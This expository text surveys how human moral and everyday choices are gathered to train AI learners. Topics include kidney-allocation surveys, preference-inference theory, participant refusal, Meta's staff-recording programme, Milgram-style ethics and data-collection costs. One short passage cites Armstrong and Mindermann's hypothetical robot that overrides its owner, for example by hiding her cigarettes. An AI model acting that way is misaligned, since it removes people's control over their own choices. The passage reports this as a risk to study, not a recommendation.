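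### Being watched

People who know they are being recorded may act the way they want others to see them. Bostyn and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the gap in the mouse experiment, since a written answer is an easy way to appear virtuous. But the experimenter stayed in the room during the real version, so people were being watched then too.

There is little evidence on how much being observed affects people's choices. FeldmanHall and colleagues found no significant link between feeling watched and keeping money, but only 15 people answered the question, and a sample that small would usually miss any correlation below about 0.5. Sütfeld and colleagues measured how strongly participants tended to give socially approved answers, and found that this tendency had at most a small effect on their choices. The review by Pucci and Gagliardi includes a study in which 33 people used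 virtual-reality headsets at home. All of those who faced the trolley problem diverted the trolley, and 60 percent of those who faced the footbridge dilemma pushed, much as in laboratory studies, but they still knew that researchers would see their choices. A proper test would randomly assign people to act with or without an observer.

People often have an audience in life, so removing the observer from a scenario is not always the right goal. A driver with a child in the back seat may drive more carefully than the same driver alone. A model meant to predict driving in both situations needs examples of both, with the passenger recorded as part of the state. Being observed can also affect behaviour in natural cases. For example, the volunteers in the SHRP 2 driving study knew there were cameras in their cars.

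### Getting closer to life

The most direct remedy is to give participants' choices real consequences. If carrying out every choice is too expensive, the designer can tell participants that one of their answers, drawn at random, will be carried out. This works for choices about money, meals or waiting time, but it can't be done legally or ethically when the choices involve serious harm.

Designers can also pretend that the stakes are real, as in the mouse experiment. Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people deceived in an experiment remain suspicious for months. This is a particular problem for elicitation in rounds, because participants who learn after the first round that the danger was fake may not believe in it in the second.

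Adding context is cheaper and requires no deception. FeldmanHall and colleagues' results suggest that a designer should let people make each decision separately and show them concretely what is at stake, instead of asking for a single answer to a summary. But every added detail can influence the choice, as the scenes of cruelty may have done, so the designer should vary the details between participants, or at least test a second version with different ones.

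Designers can check constructed scenarios against natural cases. For example, they could take a few dozen near-crashes recorded on real roads, rebuild them in a simulator and compare how drivers brake in the two settings. If people in the simulator consistently brake 0.3 seconds later than drivers did on the road, the learner can subtract that delay from its estimates for staged emergencies. The correction might not hold for the rarest events, which have too few natural cases to test it.

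### What a learner can infer

Written dilemmas are good evidence of what people consider relevant and what they would approve of in others, but weak evidence of how many people would act a given way, and even weaker evidence of which people would. A driving simulator can show when drivers notice a danger and what they manage to do about it, but not how much of their own safety they would give up. Choices with real stakes are the best evidence of what people do, but only for stakes of a similar kind and size, so knowing whether someone would redirect a brief electric shock may not help much to predict whether they would redirect a tram.

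Designers can combine a large written survey with a small number of real choices. Suppose 1,000 people answer a written dilemma and 660 say they would press the button. Fifty of them later face the real choice. Of the 33 who had said yes, 30 press it (91 percent), as do 12 of the 17 who had said no (71 percent). The designers can then estimate that about 84 percent of all 1,000 would press it, give or take 10 points. But the 20-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 24 points. The designers would know roughly how many people would press the button, but would need more real choices to establish whether the written answers help predict who would.

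## Would more questions settle what people value?

The calculation about the 1,000 people and the button assumed that each person has one answer, but people who see the same dilemma twice sometimes answer differently. Asking more questions can average out careless answers, but only if the person has settled values and the learner can tell which answers were careless.

### Asking the same question ten times

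*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their answers. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: years on the waiting list, life-years gained, child dependents, working hours after the transplant, obesity, past drinking, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. A session contained 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. People could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart, and the results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three.

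Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions answered each one ten times. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions every time to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

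*Response instability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that differ from their most frequent answer. It averaged between 6 and 20 percent, depending on the pair, and was lowest for the two easy pairs. Twenty percent is higher than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin for each of ten answers would score only about 38 percent on average. That score is below 50 percent because one answer usually comes up more often by chance.

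People changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested they were nearly indifferent between the two patients. The noisy-choice model predicts this. With b at 1, a person picks the worse patient 6 percent of the time if the better one leads by 2.75 points, and 20 percent of the time if the lead is 1.4. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more often.

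*Model instability* concerns the weights behind the answers. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will come out slightly different every time, even if the person's values never change. But the models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which noise alone can't explain. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.12.

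Unstable people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures; 147 people were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. A neural network trained on one person's answers at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse than the neural network for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, and nothing predicts when, no model can get more than 80 percent of those answers right.

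### A change of mind or noise?

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that follow from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or distraction. A learner should adapt to the first kind but not the second.

Repeated choices can distinguish a lasting shift from random variation. Suppose someone picks patient A five times in a row and then patient B five times in a row. Someone choosing by coin flip would produce that exact sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average. Someone who changed their mind halfway, and whose answers matched their current view 90 percent of the time, would produce it in about 35 percent of attempts. But the sequence doesn't show why the person switched.

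In the kidney study, the people with the most stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired of reading eight lines about each patient, in which case the learner should use their early answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about through practice, which would make their late answers the better guide. The answers alone can't show which happened, because someone who ended up deciding only on life-years would give the same answers either way.

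The people who were unstable on both measures kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each. They may not have had settled views yet. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about training chatbots on human feedback, draws on psychological research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever seems relevant at the time. For example, people choose differently after reading about a 90 percent survival rate than after reading about a 10 percent mortality rate. More questions would give a more precise average, but rewording them could change that average.

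Some answers that look like noise may even be consistent. Flanigan and Si point out that people who care about the overall pattern of decisions can seem inconsistent when they judge one case at a time. A participant who has favoured three parents in a row might give the next kidney to someone without children, to even things out. If the same pair came up after the participant had favoured three childless patients, they might choose the parent.

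### What a weighted sum leaves out

A learner can also be misled by people's choices if it assumes the wrong kind of decision rule. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about how they reach these decisions. The participants discussed which features should count, then explained their choices in three pairwise comparisons. Many thought that adding up weighted features, as the usual linear models do, best described how they decided. But they could say only which weights were larger, not how large they were.

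Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. One ignored the difference between one child and two, because losing a parent is terrible either way. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others counted dependents only if the patient was young, or only when the patients would gain similar numbers of life-years.

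Suppose someone values having children as much as 6 life-years, regardless of how many children there are. A linear model has to give each child the same value, for instance 2 life-years. It would then predict that this person would choose a patient with three children over a patient with one child who would gain 3 more life-years, by 6 points to 5. The person would actually choose the patient with one child, by 9 points to 6. Collecting ten times as many answers would make the estimated value per child more precise, but it wouldn't correct this error.

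A designer can fix this by allowing for thresholds and for features that affect each other's importance. Eight features form 28 pairs, so letting every pair interact raises the number of weights from 8 to 36. The learner then needs more answers to estimate the weights, so in this case asking more questions does help.

The interviews also showed that people can make the same choice for different reasons. Some participants counted unhealthy habits against a patient because the new kidney might be damaged, while others held patients responsible for their past behaviour. Both groups would favour a patient who never drank over a heavy drinker. They might disagree about someone who gave up alcohol ten years ago, so a designer who knows both reasons can write a scenario that shows which one a participant is using.

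### If the learner knew every choice

If each of the eight features had five possible values, there would be 390,625 different patients and about 76 billion pairs. Nobody could judge every pair, but it is useful to ask what a learner would know if somebody did.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. The learner's task is to use this table to work out roughly what the person wants, which Christiano calls the *easy goal inference problem*. It is easy in the sense that the learner already has everything that further questions could provide, but Christiano considers it wide open.

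People make mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. A learner that reproduces the table perfectly will reproduce the mistakes too. To do better, it needs a theory of which choices were mistakes. Comparing theories by how well they predict the data, as is usual in machine learning, doesn't help here because two theories can predict every choice in the table and still differ on which ones were mistakes.

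Christiano thinks simple assumptions about human error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally. He doubts the same assumptions would be enough for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question of what a person really wants was never well defined.

### One set of choices, three people

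Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) expressed this worry mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the procedure that turns what the person wants into what they do. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. A reward function and a planner explain someone's behaviour if together they produce it.

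Suppose a household robot has data showing that its owner always chooses cake over an apple, the bus over her bicycle, and a film over a run. At least three explanations fit these choices.

| The owner | Value of what she takes | Value of what she leaves | How she decides | What the robot should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is rational | 1 | 0 | takes the higher value | cake |
| always errs | −1 | 0 | takes the lower value | an apple |
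| has no preference | 0 | 0 | follows a fixed list: cake, bus, film | either |

All three explanations predict every choice correctly, and a fourth choice wouldn't help. If the owner takes tea over coffee, tea is worth 1 to her if she is rational and −1 if she always errs. If she has no preferences, her list just gets another entry. The robot can't solve this by asking her what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour, and an owner who always errs might say she wants cake when she doesn't.

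Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, because the behaviour can come from a planner whose output doesn't depend on the reward function. So even complete knowledge of what someone does rules out no reward function. Changing the environment helps a learner when the expert it watches acts optimally, but it doesn't help here, because each of the three explanations can be extended to cover whatever the owner does next.

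They also cite an earlier theorem about how much a learner can lose through this ignorance. Whatever the learner does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could possibly lose. For example, the robot could toss a coin to decide between cake and an apple. This loses half a point on average, whether its owner is rational or always errs, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

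### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Absurd explanations exist for everything, and scientists normally reject them because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity is not enough here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every explanation that fits also contains the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
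2. A program for the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become any of the three explanations in the table. For the rational owner, those lines give a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then choose the highest value.
3. The three explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
4. Reversing every value in an explanation, and making the planner pursue the opposite, gives another explanation of about the same length. So simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.
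5. A sensible explanation might be that the owner enjoys films but takes the bus out of laziness. It has to include which choices are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is probably longer than the three in the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first four steps for any programming language in which the extra lines are short. The fifth is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to account for such details.

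But a complicated explanation could still be the shortest. If the brain produces behaviour by combining something like wants with flawed planning, the shortest program for the behaviour might do the same. The three explanations in the table would have to include that program, so they would be slightly longer. A learner that always chose the shortest explanation would then choose the right one, but the difference would be only a few lines, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

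The fourth step is harder to avoid, because an instruction to choose the highest value is just as short as one to choose the lowest. The noisy-choice model has the same symmetry, because its predictions depend only on b(u(A) − u(B)). Someone with a b of 1 who values cake 2 points above an apple therefore makes the same choices as someone with a b of −1 who values the apple 2 points above the cake. Researchers assume that b is positive, but no record of choices could prove it.

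### Assuming how people err

Assuming that b is positive is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or what counts as rational that we can't learn from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational.

More detailed assumptions describe particular kinds of error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the preferences of language models playing games, together with their lapses, tendency to repeat earlier choices, and failure to plan ahead. A learner could model people in the same way.

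How much a learner can find out about people's preferences depends on what it assumes about how they choose. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still discovering their own preferences, such as someone trying out different film genres. If the learner assumes only that the person's choices improve, so that their average loss shrinks towards zero, it can identify the best genre. But they prove that no method can reliably recover how much the person likes each genre under this assumption. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers reveals little about whether they prefer comedy to horror. If the learner instead assumes that the person keeps choosing noisily while their estimates improve, it can recover the values of all the genres, up to a constant.

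If a learner starts from a wrong assumption, more data can make it more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose someone who wants to quit smoking smokes on 90 days out of 100. With b at 1, the noisy-choice model puts smoking 2.2 points above not smoking, with a margin of error of 0.65. After 10,000 days at the same rate, the margin of error falls to 0.065, but the model still wrongly ranks smoking higher.

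Assuming that people make mistakes carries a risk of its own. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. If it believes its owner wants to quit smoking, it may hide her cigarettes. If it is wrong about her, it will overrule a choice she meant to make.

Designers can also build in assumptions without noticing. In a later talk, Armstrong gives the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes something it should have kept. The programmer calls this a bug and fixes it, but the fix reflects their own values. Armstrong says this tends to work because people's values are similar. Relying on the designer's values is riskier for kidney allocation, where the people in the interview study disagreed about whether dependents or past crimes should count at all.

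### Making mistakes visible

A designer can also create scenarios in which mistakes are easier to recognise. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare cards. Her call fits two opposite goals, because she could be trusting the odds and trying to win money, or trusting Bob's confidence and trying to flatter him by letting him win.

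A designer could try to settle the matter by showing Alice that Bob has the winning hand. If she still calls, she probably isn't playing for the money. Showing her the hand rules out one possible mistake, a false belief about the cards, but the conclusion still assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

The attention checks in the kidney survey relied on a similar idea. In some pairs, one patient would gain no life-years and was certain to reject the organ. Choosing that patient is clearly a mistake, assuming nobody wants to waste a kidney. But people may make more mistakes, and different kinds of mistakes, when the choice is hard.

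In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer goals even from failed actions by assuming that people plan part of the way, act, and then plan again. For example, someone who walks up to a locked door and goes back for the key probably wanted to get through the door from the start.

Moral dilemmas rarely have anything as clear as a locked door. People don't even agree on what is rational in simple gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

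### Asking for reasons

Choices alone can't show why people changed their minds, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons as well. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, in writing or through structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret their choices.

Other records can help too. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a survey about humanitarian aid that records how long people take over each decision and how confident they are. It also changes the conditions partway through to see how people respond to new information. At the end, it shows participants a breakdown of their choices into seven criteria and tells them that any such breakdown is a normative choice. The researchers validated their model on a synthetic population, so we don't yet know how useful these extra records are for understanding real people.

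People's reasons are not always reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI-written responses. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the chosen response for the other one, and participants failed to notice 91 percent of the time. Some of those who missed the swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so their explanations had some value. People may also be more attentive when they care about the subject. In an earlier study of moral attitudes, participants failed to notice 67 percent of the time.

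Explaining a choice can also change it. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed an opinion they had given earlier. One had said a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then started treating them as a sign of quality of life. The learner gets a more considered view, but perhaps not the one the person would have acted on without the interview. Interviews are also slow, and each of these covered only three pairs.

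### Settling for prediction

A designer can avoid the problem by training the learner only to predict what people will do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't prevent this, because all the explanations that fit make the same predictions. Asking more questions generally improves the predictions, though people's unstable answers limit how accurate they can get. Prediction is enough for a car that has to anticipate other drivers, or for a survey of whom the public would give a kidney to.

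But a learner that only predicts people can't improve on them. A car that copied the virtual-reality drivers who had two seconds to react would hit the five people just as often as those drivers did.

Even a small improvement on a person's choices requires an assumption about which ones were mistakes. Suppose someone picks patient A eight times out of ten. A learner that copied this exactly would pick patient B a fifth of the time. Most designers would probably make it pick A every time, assuming the two choices of B were slips. But if the person chose B in the last two answers, after thinking it over, the designer would be discarding the only answers the person still agrees with.

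## What are people unwilling to do, and what may they not be asked to do?

Some people leave a study after one session, won't say who should get a donated kidney, or object to being recorded. Ethics committees also forbid some scenarios that plenty of people would enter. Refusals and prohibitions both leave gaps in the data. A designer can try to persuade people who refuse, or estimate what they would have answered, but an ethics committee's rules apply even when everyone is willing.

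### What refusal does to the data

Suppose a designer invites 1,000 people to choose between options A and B, and 600 take part.

| Group | People | Number who would choose A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Refuse | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The learner has data only from the first row, so it estimates 80 percent when the true figure is 60. The error equals the share of people who refuse, multiplied by the difference between those who answer and those who refuse (0.4 × 50 points = 20 points). Increasing the sample from 600 answers to 60,000 cuts the margin of error from about 3 points to 0.3, but the estimate still centres on 80 percent.

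Without any information about the refusers, the designer knows only that between 48 and 88 percent of the people invited would choose A. The designer could narrow this range by picking 100 refusers at random and trying harder to reach them, with a phone call or a shorter questionnaire. If all 100 answer and 30 choose A, the estimate for everyone invited becomes 60 percent, give or take about 4 points. In practice, some will refuse again, and they may differ most from the participants.

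Survey researchers often give more weight to answers from groups that rarely take part, such as young men. This works if the young men who answer resemble the ones who don't, but not if people stay away because of their opinion about the dilemma.

Volunteers may also be unusually willing to do as they are told. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in experiments on following orders, including orders to give someone real shocks. Perhaps laboratories make people obedient, or perhaps people who dislike taking orders don't sign up. If the second explanation is right, a learner trained on volunteers' behaviour will underestimate how often people in general refuse an instruction.

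### Declining to trade lives

Some people think it is wrong to compare the value of two lives, or to decide by survey who should die. A website with only two buttons gives them no way to say so. Suppose 30 out of 100 visitors object to choosing between a child and an elderly man, and 63 of the other 70 would save the child. If the objectors leave, the data will show 90 percent saving the child. If they stay and click at random, the figure will be about 78 percent. In both cases, researchers who see only the percentage can't tell that almost a third of the visitors reject the question.

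Adding an option not to choose is the simplest remedy, but it should be separate from "I can't decide". Someone who can't decide probably sees the options as nearly equal, so a small change, such as saving two children instead of one, should settle it. But a person who rejects the comparison may still reject it when there are five children. A learner that treats this refusal as a near-tie will wrongly infer that the person values both outcomes about equally.

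A car still has to do something when its owner won't choose, so the study's designer should also ask objectors what the car should do by default. They might prefer that it stay on course or choose at random. An exit button also attracts people who want to finish quickly, so using it should take about as much effort as answering.

### Dropping out

People can also agree to take part and then stop. In the repeated kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues, 1,410 people took part and 1,227 passed all the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, 318 completed at least four, and 132, or 9 percent of the 1,410 who started, completed all five.

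The finding that people change 6 to 20 percent of their answers therefore applies only to the 404 who came back twice. The others may have been more careless, or busier. Even those who left after one session had answered the six repeated pairs twice, so researchers could check whether they were less consistent in that session than the people who stayed.

Drop-out affected the explanations more than the choices. Keswani and colleagues asked people to describe their decision strategy only at the end of the fifth session, so those descriptions come from the participants who stayed that long.

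### Recording staff at Meta

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. It wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents to operate a computer. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the models "need real examples of how people actually use [computers]", such as navigating dropdown menus. The employees were doing their ordinary work, so these were natural cases.

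Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when one employee asked how to opt out of the company's recording software, the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that nobody could on a work laptop. The software could record Gmail, so he suggested not checking personal email there. European privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from using the software in Europe. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, employees became convinced that they were training their replacements.

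The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition by early June. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. The internal memo described in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) also promised to reduce the drain on laptop batteries. Both changes addressed real complaints, but neither would have reassured someone who feared losing their job to the resulting system.

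On 22 June, Meta suspended the programme. Paul and Singh report that all Meta staff had been able to access sensitive data from the recordings, including private conversations and information about performance. Meta had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. One employee pointed out that thousands of colleagues had opened tax and medical records on their work computers. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in mid-September that the programme was still suspended and that the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

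Each version of the programme would have left different gaps. Compulsory recording avoids volunteer bias among American staff, but they may stop doing personal tasks on a computer they know is recording them. A pause button lets staff keep sensitive tasks out of the data, so a learner would get few examples of people filling in a tax form. Optional recording covers only willing staff, and nobody knows how many would agree. The petition's signatures amount to less than 3 percent of Meta's worldwide workforce, but more people may be unwilling to be recorded, since signing a petition against an employer takes more courage than declining an invitation.

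A constructed scenario would have avoided much of the privacy problem. Meta could have paid volunteers to carry out set tasks on computers with invented accounts and tax records. The recordings would have shown less of how real work unfolds over a day, but Meta's stated examples were menus and keyboard shortcuts, which work the same way with invented data.

### Consent, review and deception

Researchers normally need *informed consent*, which means people know before they agree what a study involves, what the risks are and what will happen to their data. Participants must also be free to leave without a penalty. When Meta began recording its American staff, they could avoid it only by not using their work laptops.

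*Ethics review* is an outside check on a study before it begins. A committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reads the plan and weighs the risks to participants against what researchers might learn. Universities generally require this review. The American federal rules mainly cover federally funded research, so a company that collects training data with its own money may not need outside approval. Bosworth told Meta's staff that the recording project had completed a privacy review, and when they asked what kind, he said "the usual kind".

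Deception conflicts with informed consent, because people can't knowingly agree to something that researchers have misdescribed. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method would work. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they expect to cause physical pain or severe distress. Afterwards they must *debrief* participants, or tell them the truth, and allow them to withdraw their data. Removing one person's influence from a trained learner is hard, so designers should start training only after the debriefing.

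Withholding details from participants is usually easier to justify than lying to them. For example, drivers in a simulator can agree to face unexpected hazards without knowing that a sign gantry will collapse in front of them.

### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the 1960s are the best-known example of research that today's rules prevent. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) summarises the procedure. Participants believed they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. A rigged lottery made each of them the "teacher", who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, at a higher voltage each time. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks but screamed in protest. In one version, 65 percent of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450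 volts. Almost all participants showed signs of distress.

That 65 percent depended heavily on the set-up, though it is often quoted as a fact about human nature. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6 percent went to the maximum. The rate varied with how close the participant was to the learner and to the experimenter, among other things. A system trained on one version would have predicted the others poorly.

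The experiments set off a long debate about deceiving people and exposing them to such distress. Researchers can no longer repeat them in full, but they have found several partial substitutes, each of which reproduces a different aspect of the originals.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, kept the deception but stopped at the tenth of thirty switches, marked 150 volts. They screened out people who might handle stress badly, told the rest at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay, and explained the deception immediately afterwards. A clinical psychologist was on call. In the standard version, 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten switches. Among those who had first taught the learner the material, 31 of 40 did. That difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to prompt the second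 group significantly more often. Researchers can use the short procedure to learn what makes people hesitate, but not how many would have gone to 450 volts. The screening also excluded people who might have reacted most strongly.

Slater and colleagues removed the deception instead. Their learner was a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her, while the other 11 communicated with her mostly by text. The table compares the groups.

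| | Saw and heard her | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 of 23 | 11 of 11 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 of 23 | 1 of 11 |
| Average heart rate at rest | 70 | 78 |
| Average heart rate near the end | 78 | 79 |

Two participants emphasised the right answers as they read them out, to help the virtual victim. The virtual version reproduced stress and reluctance without deceiving participants. But it can't show how many people would obey if they thought the victim was real, because those who carried on to the end may have remembered that they were hurting no one.

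A third method used professional actors. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) had 14 actors develop characters with a director and then enter the scenario without knowing everything about it. This allowed the study to use Milgram's own procedure up to the maximum shock. However, an actor in character may do what they think the character would do, and they could be wrong.

### Why realism is hard to get honestly

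To make participants believe that someone is suffering, a designer must either cause real suffering or mislead them. The experiments with real shocks, described earlier, used volunteers as recipients and had to keep the pain brief and harmless. Milgram misled his participants. If a designer does neither, participants know that no one is being hurt.

The problem is smaller for scenarios that test perception or skill, or whose real stakes are acceptable, such as modest sums of money. It is worst for the cases that moral dilemmas are about, where people would have to harm someone or risk their own lives.

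Even simulation doesn't avoid the problem completely, because the experiment would have revealed little if the virtual learner had upset nobody. A scenario can also affect people after it ends. Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, placed men in a virtual bar where a group harassed a woman. Those who had also experienced the scene as the woman were less likely to conform in a later obedience scenario. That may be a good outcome for the men, but a designer who studies the same people over several rounds can't assume that earlier rounds haven't changed them.

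### Distressing work and filmed homes

A learner that has to recognise unacceptable behaviour needs people to label examples of it. Active learning can make this work more unpleasant, because a method that searches for the worst behaviour it can generate will show people one bad scene after another. A paid worker might see hundreds of these scenes a day, compared with perhaps ten in an afternoon for a volunteer.

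Workers also find it harder to refuse. Platformer notes that automated systems closely monitored Facebook's content moderators, who could lose their jobs over a few errors a week, and that data labellers face similar surveillance and insecurity. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators over the psychological harm of their work. Employers can describe the material in advance, limit hours and let workers skip items without losing pay. But skipping creates the same problem as refusal. If only the least sensitive workers label the most violent videos, their labels may understate how disturbing other people would find the videos.

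Robot developers need recordings of housework, and some pay for footage from real homes. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports on men and women who film themselves doing chores, and Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, describes similar work in China. The person wearing the camera can consent to the recording, but it may also capture a visitor, a child, or a letter whose writer has not consented. Documents raise the same problem. Roytburg mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real work from previous jobs, with instructions to remove confidential material. The contractors' former employers and clients had no say in this.

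Filming in a staged kitchen solves most of these problems, but then all the data come from one tidy kitchen. A compromise is to film in real homes only when everyone present has agreed, let people delete recordings before they send them, and blur faces and papers before anyone else sees the footage.

### Milder stakes, third-person questions and payment

When a scenario is too harmful to stage, a designer can stage a milder one and extrapolate, but the extrapolation can be badly wrong. In the virtual experiment, six of the 23 people who could see the learner stopped early. The first stopped after nine shocks, and three stopped only after the nineteenth, when the learner's head had slumped forward. If the session had ended a third of the way through, as Grzyb and Dolinski's did, all 23 would have counted as obedient. Mild scenarios are more reliable for comparing conditions than for predicting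 what people do in severe ones.

Asking about a third person is gentler still. A designer can ask what a nurse should do, or what most nurses would do, instead of asking nurses to imagine letting a patient die. People who won't put themselves in the situation may still answer, and they have less reason to flatter themselves. But asking what a nurse should do measures approval, and asking what most nurses would do measures beliefs about other people, which can be wrong. In the experiment with money and shocks, most outsiders wrongly expected people to keep less money once the shocks were real.

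Payment mainly attracts people who had no objection but didn't think the study was worth their time. It also affects the mix of volunteers. Grzyb and Dolinski advertised on a website for people seeking extra work, and their participants were 29 years old on average. A designer can measure this effect by randomly varying the payment offered. Suppose that 40 percent of people accept £5, and 85 percent of those choose A, while 60 percent accept £20, and 80 percent of those choose A. Out of every 100 people invited, 34 choose A at the lower rate and 48 at the higher one. The extra £15 brings in 20 more people, of whom 14, or 70 percent, choose A. Since people who join only for the higher payment choose A less often, those who refuse even £20 may choose it less often still.

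This calculation assumes that the money affects who takes part but not how they answer. Higher pay may make people feel obliged to continue, or tempt those who badly need the money to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Letting people keep the full amount if they leave early reduces the pressure to continue, but not the temptation to sign up. Some people will refuse at any price because they think the question is wrong, so a designer who wants to know their views has to ask about their objection.

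## What does elicited behaviour cost, and where do returns fall?

Higher pay brings in some people who would otherwise refuse, but it makes every response more expensive. To decide how much data to collect, a designer needs to know what each response costs and how much the next one is likely to teach the learner.

### A simple budget

The total cost is roughly

B + N × t × w / (1 − q) + K

where B is the cost of building the scenario, N is the number of usable responses, t is the minutes each one takes, and w is the wage per minute. The designer discards a share q of the responses, and K is the cost of checking them.

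Participants in the repeated kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues earned $12 an hour and made 60 choices per session of about 22 minutes, or about 7 cents per choice. The 404 people in the analysis completed 1,662 sessions. If each of the other 1,006 participants completed one session, the total pay was about $11,700, and 38 percent of it paid for answers the researchers didn't use. On that assumption, each choice they used cost about 12 cents.

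The apple-collecting experiment, in which people explored a simulated arena and rated videos, took 170 hours of their time. The table prices those hours at $19.46 each, the average hourly pay in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), where people played a cooking game with AI partners. Its other assumptions are that a tenth of the recordings are unusable, staff cost $60 an hour, and building and checking take the hours shown. It leaves out computing and recruitment fees.

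| | Kidney survey | Apple arena |
|---|---|---|
| Building the scenario | $3,600 (60 hours) | $24,000 (400 hours) |
| Usable responses | $7,300 (609 hours) | $3,300 (170 hours) |
| Discarded responses | $4,400 (369 hours) | $400 (19 hours) |
| Checking | $1,200 (20 hours) | $2,400 (40 hours) |
| Total | $16,500 | $30,100 |

The survey used far more of people's time than the arena did, even though each answer took only 22 seconds. Participants' pay makes up about 70 percent of the survey's budget but only 12 percent of the arena's. Once the arena is built, another 170 hours of play is cheap, so a designer who has paid for a simulator should usually collect plenty of data in it.

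The share of discarded data depends on the research question. Keswani and colleagues needed people who came back at least twice. If one session had been enough, they would have lost only the 13 percent of participants who failed an attention check.

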